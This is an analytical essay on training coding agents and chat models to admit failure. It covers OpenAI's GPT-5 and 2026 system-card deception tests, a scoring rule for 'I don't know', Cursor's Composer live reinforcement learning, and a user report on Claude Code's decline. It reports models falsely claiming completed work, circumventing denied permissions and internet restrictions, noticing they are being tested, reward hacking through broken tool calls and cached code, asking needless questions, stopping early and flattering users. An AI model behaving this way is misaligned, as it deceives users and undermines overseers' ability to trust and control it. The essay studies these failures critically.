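A rate of wrong declines is also missing, and it matters because an agent that called every task impossible would score 100% on this test. SWE-bench, where every task has a solution, offers some indirect reassurance. OpenAI says codex-1 performed about as well on it as the original o3, and a model that had learned to give up too easily would probably have done worse.

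*The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, a commentary on the launch, calls false completion a common pattern in similar models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published that September for the next Codex model, gives results for malware requests and hostile instructions hidden in code, but no new results for false completion.

### GPT-5 and tasks with a missing piece

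By then, OpenAI had applied the same idea to its main model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or invented prior experiences. OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning can teach this behavior, because a model may learn to trick a grader that makes mistakes when doing so earns a high reward.

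For GPT-5, it put the model in tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. There were three kinds of task:

- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish;
- questions that required a tool, such as web browsing, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors;
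- requests with something important missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't attached.

OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, with o3. The first three rows of the table show the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the model declined questions it should have declined, so higher is better.

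| Test | What was wrong with the task | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding deception | An obstacle the agent couldn't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | The tools didn't work | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images | OpenAI had removed every image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | The question was unanswerable, ill-posed or underspecified | 44% | 53% |

The improvement is large in the first three tests, which closely resemble the tasks OpenAI trained on. It is much smaller on AbstentionBench, a test by outside researchers, where the model still answered almost half the questions it should have declined. GPT-5 may have learned to recognize particular obstacles better than unanswerable questions in general. The two measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

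OpenAI also split the coding tasks by type of obstacle, and GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 types. OpenAI briefly caused confusion by getting the headline coding figure wrong in a launch chart. The corrected chart gave 16.5%, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

Rates like these depend heavily on what counts as deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran its own checks on GPT-5, including an impossible coding task. It later adopted a stricter definition of deception for that task, as it explains in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

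The best evidence about ordinary use comes from a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check the models' reasoning for signs of deception, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. When OpenAI checked the monitor, about one flag in five was wrong, and the monitor missed about one deceptive response in six. Many of the flagged cases were also minor. Still, the flagged rate fell by more than half, so the training seems to have had some effect outside the artificial tests.

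Users' dislike of declines could still affect GPT-5 through ChatGPT's router, which chose which version of the model handled each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on several signals, including how often users preferred a response, when they switched models and whether answers were correct. If users disliked honest declines, the router could learn to send their questions to whichever version declined less, even though OpenAI had trained the reasoning version to admit failure. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened.

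### The 2026 models

OpenAI kept running these deception tests on later models, but it also began counting needless questions against them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added a category called "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a behaviour that its earlier research had classed as deceptive but that users would be more likely to call lazy. A model now had to admit when it couldn't continue, but not pretend to need permission when it could. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that asks for less guidance and "keeps going until it's done".

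The closest recent figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September. In a coding test, OpenAI counts misleading statements in the agent's final message, such as false claims that it has completed an action, checked its work or still has a job running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI asks the model a question that would normally need a web search, gives it no working search tool, and counts how often its final message fails to mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

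OpenAI then updated some of its tests. An appendix from late September gives failure rates on the missing-search-tool test of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra. When OpenAI gave Astra simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year, its failure rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%, so a long deadline didn't make the model noticeably less candid.

The 2026 rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra aren't comparable with the 2025 figure for GPT-5, which deceived users in 11% of broken-tool tasks, because the tests differ. The 2025 test covered tools that failed or returned errors during browsing, whereas the 2026 test only measures whether the model mentions that search is unavailable. OpenAI also warns elsewhere in the card that its datasets and graders change, and that readers shouldn't generally compare safety scores with those in older cards. Honesty may well have worsened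 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures aren't enough to show that it did.

The figures don't reflect normal use either, because OpenAI picked coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the prompt its own products use to prevent it. A company that builds its own agent on the model would have to write such a prompt itself.

A broader comparison used 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to agents. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. Low-severity flags, which often concern overstated confidence or success, appeared on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction is smaller than in the specialized tests, but these tasks are closer to real work.

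OpenAI also tested whether the models stop when they meet a barrier, such as a denied permission. A model fails if it looks for a way around the barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on this particular test.

Astra may have partly recognized that it was being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of very hard cybersecurity problems, Astra's reasoning about how it was being assessed seemed to focus mostly on whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model trained on infeasible tasks could learn to admit failure when a task looks deliberately impossible, but remain less candid when a user's file is missing by accident. Independent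 tests are therefore a useful check, and tests of 2026 agents still find many reporting failed work as complete.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Training on broken environments requires the developer to know that a task is infeasible. Most questions do have an answer, and the issue is whether the model has learned it. In September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which proposed a way to score answers to such questions.

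OpenAI's efforts target the right-or-wrong grading that rewards guessing. Developers compete on benchmarks graded this way, so a model that guesses looks better than one that admits uncertainty.

Under their rule, an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold stated in the instructions for each question. "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

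p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is zero when p equals t, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower, so the penalty encourages the model to follow the stated threshold.

At t = 0.75, where an error loses 3 points, answering with 90% confidence scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. Answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know" instead. At exactly 75% confidence, both choices have the same average score. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and restores ordinary scoring.

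Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers. More unusually, the proposed benchmarks would also give the model the size of the penalty. Testers could then check whether it answers less often when the penalty is larger. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring because a few separate honesty tests would have little influence while the main ones still rewarded guessing.

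OpenAI illustrates the problem with two small reasoning models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly without web access. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. By subtraction, the newer model declined about 52% of the questions and the older one about 1%. o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

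The next table applies the proposed penalties to these two models and larger related models, using figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 card, expressed per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 15 | −65 |
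| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54 | 8 | −84 |

A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per error, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%, reverses the order of the two small models and puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. At t = 0.75, every model in the table would have scored better by declining every question. This comparison is a little unfair because the models hadn't been told about the penalty and might have declined more often if they had.

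The larger GPT-5 model still declined only about 5% of the questions and got 40% wrong. So OpenAI's most striking example of restraint comes from a small model, and its stronger reasoning model mostly kept guessing on this test. The GPT-5 card reports accuracy and errors side by side but doesn't combine them in a score with a stated threshold.

The proposal also fits questions better than long tasks. An agent that spends ten minutes confirming that a database doesn't exist would score zero, the same as an agent that immediately gives up on an easy task. OpenAI's training for Codex and GPT-5 goes further by rewarding correct admissions of failure. Any penalty for errors works only if the grader can recognize them.

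### Would users leave?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, accepts the paper's mathematics but argues that its remedy would ruin ChatGPT. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, published in The Conversation in September 2025, he writes that people are used to getting a confident answer to almost anything, and that many would quickly go elsewhere if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions.

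Xing thinks D, the cost of a decline in the decision rule, is high, whereas Kalai and colleagues' scoring sets it to zero. Which of the two small models is the better product depends on D. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the developer and an error costs 1. On the SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini is then better than the model that guesses as long as a decline costs less than about 0.92. If users notice only 30% of errors, so that an error costs 0.3 on average, it is better only while a decline costs less than about 0.25.

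Xing's evidence for a high D is thin. In a Salt Lake City air-quality monitoring project he was involved in, he says, people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays that showed confident readings, even when those readings later proved inaccurate. This is relevant, but he gives no figures, and looking at a display less often isn't the same as cancelling a subscription. The experiment in which participants rated hallucinations above refusals supports him on immediate reactions, but it doesn't show that people leave.

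The claim that users would rapidly abandon ChatGPT and the figure of 30% are both conjectures. Xing bases the figure on the paper's analysis of uncertain facts in training data. But that analysis covers facts such as obscure people's birthdays, which a model may have seen only once, and doesn't estimate how many ordinary users' questions a careful model would have to decline. Most people who ask ChatGPT to rewrite an email or explain a recipe don't need such facts.

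Instead of guessing or declining, a model can also often look up the answer, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default. The 52% decline rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini comes from a test without web access, on questions that OpenAI had chosen largely because its earlier models got them wrong. OpenAI used mini versions of GPT-5 in ChatGPT once people reached their usage limits, so it evidently didn't think this readiness to decline made the model unfit for a mass product.

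A developer could also set different thresholds for different uses, such as a low one for suggesting film titles and a high one for drug doses. This answers part of Xing's objection, because a consumer chatbot wouldn't have to be as cautious as a medical one. But the developer would still choose the threshold, so a company that fears losing users could set it low and keep most of the guessing.

Xing also argues that measuring confidence is expensive, since a system may need to generate and compare several possible answers, and a service with millions of users would have to do this all day. OpenAI had already partly answered this in its summary of the paper, where it said that a model needs much less computation to recognize its limits than to be accurate. A small model that can't process Māori can easily recognize that it can't answer a question in Māori. This is harder for a model with some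 ability in the language, so Xing's argument about cost is stronger in that case.

Businesses have a stronger reason than casual users to pay for honesty. If an agent wrongly reports that it has deployed a security fix, the buyer could lose far more than if the agent had admitted failure. Xing accepts that the economics change when errors are expensive, as in chip design or medicine, but he thinks consumer products still set developers' priorities. OpenAI's work on Codex is evidence against the strongest form of that view, because the company said false claims of completion damaged the product and worked to reduce them in training. But paying for reliability isn't quite the same as paying for an agent that declines tasks. Many buyers would prefer an agent that succeeds more often, and a developer can provide that by improving its model's skill without making it more candid.

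### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI took a more visible commercial risk when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it was holding it back because the model hadn't met its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

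Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up when a task became hard. Users had been asking since 2023 for models that gave up less often. OpenAI still judged the model unfit for release because it fell short on staying within what users had authorized and on telling them clearly what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* relays both Jain's remarks and OpenAI's reasons.

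The decision and Jain's explanation are on the record, but the details are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose its actions, and most other outlets repeated its account. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also gives safety standards as the reason. None of this coverage includes deception rates or describes the tests, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models would have met the same standard.

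The cost to OpenAI is also unknown. The timing was bad. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out that the announcement came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI didn't lose all of its investment, because it kept the underlying model for more reinforcement learning, and it had started selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier.

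Releasing the model would also have been risky for OpenAI. Agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. Asianet Newsable also mentions an upcoming Senate hearing on rogue AI and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A model that misreported its own actions could have made these problems worse. OpenAI may have been acting on principle, protecting its business, or both.

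In this case, a developer accepted a delay because of concerns about a model's honesty and overreach. Nobody reported that GPT-6.1 Astra declined too much, so the case doesn't show whether a developer would accept lower sales from a model that declines more.

Training a model to give up less may make it less honest about its work. Jain told reporters that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", which could refer to this or to a more general conflict between safety and capability. Both changes appeared in GPT-6.1 Astra, and rewarding a model for finishing hard tasks could plausibly encourage it to overstep its permissions or overstate its results. But the model may have differed from its predecessor in many other ways. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without the rewards for persistence, then compare how honestly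 they report failure on the same infeasible tasks.

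## Cursor's Composer: training on users' reactions, 2026

When OpenAI trained its models to admit failure, it knew which tasks were infeasible because it had broken them itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its coding agent, Composer, directly on users' approval and annoyance. At one point, the resulting reward taught Composer to hand too much work back to users.

### The five-hour loop

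Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of a codebase and a program scores the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer much more easily than it can copy the programmer. Cursor therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning on live use. Its account, which *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026) dates to 26 March, describes a repeating cycle:

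1. Cursor puts a checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model, into its product behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards and updates the model.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant losses.
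5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback comes from the same or nearly the same version of the model that Cursor is about to change. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on feedback about an older version makes them more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of it.

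Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. Cursor keeps the details of its rewards secret, and Cassano wouldn't describe them when the interviewer asked.

Cursor uses live training to refine a model that already works. Composer first learns to reason and use tools in simulations, where it might attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and Cursor can compare the attempts. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so if Composer responds with a question, Cursor never finds out how an immediate edit would have gone.

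### The results for Composer 1.5

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay users experience) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but all except the drop in latency are small. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

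None of these measures shows directly whether Composer was declining the right tasks. The share of edits that persist can rise because an agent attempts less. Suppose, with invented figures, that users keep 90% of Composer's edits on 80 routine requests and 40% on 20 risky ones, or 80 of 100 edits. If Composer starts asking questions on the risky requests instead, users keep 72 of 80 edits, so the rate rises from 80% to 90% although users keep eight fewer edits. An agent also responds sooner when it asks a quick question than when it writes code. Cursor doesn't say whether it ran its A/B tests before or after correcting the behaviour described below, so some of the improvement could have come from Composer attempting less.

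GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. It originally optimized Copilot's suggestions for acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then began optimizing for other measures also, including how many of the suggested characters users accepted and kept.

### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

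Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as calls to a tool that doesn't exist, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had originally discarded examples with invalid calls from its training data, which seems reasonable because such calls are little evidence of the code's quality, but this meant those examples never earned a negative reward.

Training can produce this behaviour without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and did it deliberately. Suppose that on a certain kind of hard task, Composer makes a valid attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the broken calls become more likely even though training doesn't directly adjust them.

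Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples. It doesn't say how common the broken calls had become, how large the penalty is or how it discovered the problem.

A broken call is worse for the user than an honest decline, because it neither does the work nor explains why the work can't be done. Penalizing broken calls therefore discourages nothing useful, but it doesn't teach Composer to say "I can't do this" either. Whether Composer learns to say that depends on how Cursor rewards the reply, which Cursor also doesn't disclose. If a user reacts with an annoyed message and Cursor counts it against the reply, Composer could learn to avoid honest declines too.

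### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes. At one point, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wouldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say they want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of "a particular quirk in our reward function", the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behaviour. It hasn't explained the quirk or how it changed the reward.

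Cursor also trained Tab, its autocomplete model, on live use. To make Tab show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it, Cursor proposes a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. A reward of 0 for showing nothing makes sense for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked it for anything, whereas a Composer user has asked for work and is waiting for it.

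An invented example shows how a reward could lead Composer to ask questions instead of making edits. Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, so asking earns more whenever p is below 50%. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, asking earns more only when 2p − 1 is less than −0.2, or p is below 40%. In the decision rule for declining, this penalty raises D, the penalty for a decline, from 0 to 0.2.

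| Chance that the edit succeeds | Average reward for editing | Better choice if a question costs nothing | Better choice if a question costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | Ask | Ask |
| 45% | −0.1 | Ask | Edit |
| 60% | 0.2 | Edit | Edit |
| 90% | 0.8 | Edit | Edit |

With this reward, Composer would still edit whenever it was likely to succeed. Cursor's reward evidently had a worse fault, since its incentive never reversed. Perhaps failed edits lost reward while successful ones gained little or nothing. If a success earns 0 and a failure −1, asking is better whenever the chance of success is below 100%. A penalty of 0.2 for asking would lower that threshold only to 80%. This explanation is a guess, but it shows that a small error in the reward can make an agent decline work it would nearly always get right.

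A flat penalty also doesn't distinguish useful questions from needless ones. Suppose an immediate edit has a 45% chance of success on each of two requests. One is ambiguous, and the user's answer would raise the chance to 90%. The other is clear but technically difficult, and an answer would change nothing. If Cursor scores each reply separately, a question gets −0.2 and an edit −0.1 in both cases, so Composer learns to edit without asking.

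If the reward for an edit also counts toward the question before it, asking about the ambiguous request scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while asking about the difficult one scores −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. Composer would then learn to ask only when the answer helps. Cursor doesn't disclose whether its reward assigns credit this way.

When a task is infeasible, stopping earns −0.2 and an edit earns −1 if the user sees that it doesn't work. But Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a fake fix earns more on average than stopping honestly if more than 40% of users accept it before the fault shows. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This would help with faults that are visible by the time the task is finished.

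### What the edit rate can't show

Cursor's experience suggests that feedback from users doesn't always push agents to attempt more. People rate refusals poorly, but a reward built partly from their reactions produced an agent that handed too much work back to users, because part of the reward depended on code that the agent could choose not to write. Whether feedback makes an agent attempt more or less depends on how the developer converts reactions into scores and which replies it leaves unscored.

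The correction is also a documented case of a developer changing an agent's training so that it would hand less work back to users. Cursor had good reason to do this, since a coding agent that keeps asking questions isn't much use. But Cursor describes the problem and the fix in terms of how often Composer edited code, and that rate doesn't show which questions were needed. If the share of requests that end in an edit falls from 70% to 60%, 100 fewer requests in every 1,000 lead to an edit. Those requests may have been clear ones that Composer could have handled, or ambiguous ones on which it used to guess. Bringing the rate back to 70% reverses the fall whether the missing edits were useful work or guesses.

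Cursor could separate the two by sampling conversations and checking whether the user's answer contained anything that wasn't already in the request or the code. It could also check whether Composer's next edit depended on that answer. Jackson and colleagues report neither check.

They argue that reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted, is harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is persuasive for failures that users notice and that affect the reward. But both of Composer's tricks worked because the broken calls never entered the training data and the unwritten edits never received a score. Users may well have been annoyed, but that didn't stop either behaviour from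 developing.

### Later versions of Composer

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale training in simulated environments, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. It lists penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor sometimes checked tool calls more strictly in training than in the product. Some other developers discard training runs that exceed the maximum length, which could create the same loophole as discarding broken calls. Cursor kept those runs, though its stated reason is that discarding them brought no benefit in small trials.

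The report also documents a penalty for effort, which is relevant to the old suspicion that developers train models to do less. Cursor subtracts

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)],

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent used, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the first unit of effort costs about 0.83 and the hundredth about 0.10. Composer therefore has a strong incentive to be quick on easy tasks and a weaker one on long tasks. Cursor says this taught the model efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once. It could also encourage laziness if the scoring failed to catch skipped work, but the report contains no evidence that it did.

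Cursor has tests that come closer to distinguishing needed questions from needless ones. One measures how Composer handles ambiguous prompts, and another whether it avoids making edits when the user has only asked a question. The report's results section covers coding accuracy and cost, so it doesn't show whether Composer 2 asks at the right times.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a single bad step when training the next version. If an agent calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects its final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for what to write next. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The same method could discourage needless questions without penalizing every question,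 but Cursor doesn't mention using it for that.

Composer 2.5 also found new ways to earn reward. In some simulated tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Automated tests scored these tasks, so the reward favoured any method that passed them. The flaws in live training had instead favoured not attempting the task.

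Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor says it also trained a more general model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, on data that included trillions of tokens recording real interactions between developers and agents. Training on such records is different from rewarding a model for users' reactions, and the statement doesn't make clear whether Grok 4.5 had both.

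### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had the opposite problem with user feedback a year before Cursor published its account. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It didn't measure the ratings' separate effect.

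The ratings could plausibly discourage honest declines in the same way, though OpenAI doesn't discuss this. It says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. When a user asks for something impossible, the request may be at fault, but the thumbs-down still counts against the reply. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A correct decline is likely to get poor short-term feedback because its benefit comes later.

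Cursor was monitoring edit rates, so it could see them fall, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for flattery. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because A/B tests suggested that users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when the metrics look good. Cursor, which deploys a new checkpoint every five hours, has much less time for such testing, and Jackson and colleagues mention only test suites between an update and its release.

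## Claude Code, February to April 2026

Cursor learned from its monitoring that Composer was handing too much work back. Anthropic took longer to confirm a decline in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the most detailed public evidence came from a customer. On 2 April 2026, the GitHub account of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, posted a complaint that updates in February had made Claude Code unusable for complex engineering. The complaint, issue 42796 on the page where users report faults in Claude Code, drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

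The complaints about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 were mostly about single replies. Claude Code can work unattended for half an hour or more, so when it stops early to ask whether to continue, it does nothing until someone checks on it.

### What the logs recorded

Laurenzo and her collaborator Ben Vanik work on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI models. They had been running more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once, and in one weekend during the good period they merged 191,000 lines of code. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a copy of their report, covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls.

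| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that skips necessary reading is lazy in the sense used here. One symptom was Claude inserting new code between a function and the comment describing it, an easy mistake in a file one hasn't read. The report also quotes Claude calling its own work "lazy and wrong" after a correction, which is weak evidence because models readily agree with users who complain.

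Vanik also wrote a stop hook, a user-supplied program that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to end its turn. The hook searches the agent's last message for 49 phrases. If it finds one, it blocks the stop, and Claude Code gives the agent a correction as its next instruction. For "should I continue", the correction begins "Do not ask." The hook blocks only once per turn, so the agent can't get stuck in an endless loop.

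According to the report, the script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March.

| Category | Example phrase | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership-dodging | "not caused by my changes" | 73 |
| Permission-seeking | "should I continue?" | 40 |
| Early stopping | "good stopping point" | 18 |
| Calling a fault a known limitation | "future work" | 14 |
| Blaming the length of the session | "continue in a new session" | 4 |
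| Unexplained | – | 24 |
| Total as reported | | 173 |

The five categories add up to 149, and the report doesn't account for the other 24 firings. Its daily log adds up to 176. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion* repeats the categories and the total without mentioning the gap.

The split between categories is also rough. The script checks its phrases in a fixed order, starting with ownership-dodging, and stops at the first match. A message containing both "pre-existing" and "should I continue?" therefore counts only as ownership-dodging. One of the report's examples, "natural checkpoint", doesn't match any of the 49 published phrases, so the counts may come from a different version of the script.

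### One set of logs, analysed by Claude

The report was filed from Laurenzo's account, but she may not have written it. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that people connected the account to her through a LinkedIn post of hers that linked to it. In the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, the user noxa claimed to be the author and linked to the script on Vanik's GitHub page. Vanik's copy begins with a note saying that Claude produced the report from "my extensive data". VibeCodeHQ credits Laurenzo with the analysis, but most likely Claude wrote the report from Vanik's logs and Laurenzo submitted it. If so, the numbers may describe one engineer's sessions.

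A program can count file reads reliably, so having Claude analyse its own decline isn't necessarily a problem. But Claude's interpretation has to be verified, and some of it fails when checked.

The percentages imply a small baseline of about 1,160 edits between 30 January and 12 February, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Reads per edit also varied widely before anyone complained, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 in the week after. Exploring unfamiliar code requires the agent to read much more than making a planned series of changes does, so part of the later fall could reflect a change in the kind of work being done.

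In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE, and in early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. One commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested that code written at this speed may have become too tangled for any agent to maintain. Such code would cause more failed edits and interruptions even if the model had stayed the same.

The report's estimate of wasted computing is even less reliable. It counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise that it attributes partly to the decline. But its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February alone, or roughly ten for every request recorded in the whole month. The same calculation for March gives at most two per request. Missing February records would explain the difference, and the report says its January records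 are incomplete.

Some of the percentages are also based on very small counts. The user's use of "simplest" rose by 642%, which the report interprets as the user naming the model's new habit of choosing the easiest fix. Given the report's word totals, the count rose from about three to about 18.

Claude also looked for signs that Anthropic was rationing the model's reasoning at busy times. After 8 March, the estimated amount of reasoning was about 18% lower in off-peak hours than in working hours, the opposite of what rationing would cause. The report still infers rationing, because the hour of the day with the most reasoning now had 8.8 times as much as the hour with the least, up from 2.6 times. That increase depends on two early-morning hours with 13 and 50 samples. Without them, the ratio is still about 2.6.

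There is still evidence that the decline was real. Several measures worsened together, and other users described the same behaviour without having seen the script. One had already noticed that Claude kept telling him to put things aside, and had blamed a deadline he had mentioned to it. Others saw no decline, particularly those who gave the agent small, well-defined tasks, and one pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the thread can't show how common the problem was.

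### What "zero before 8 March" means

The report states that the script never fired before 8 March and presents this as evidence of a sudden change. This means little unless the script was already running, and the report doesn't say when it was installed. It says that Vanik added every phrase after an incident in which the agent tried to stop, and that he hadn't needed the script during the good period. He probably wrote it on or shortly before 8 March, so the lack of earlier firings would show only that the script didn't exist yet.

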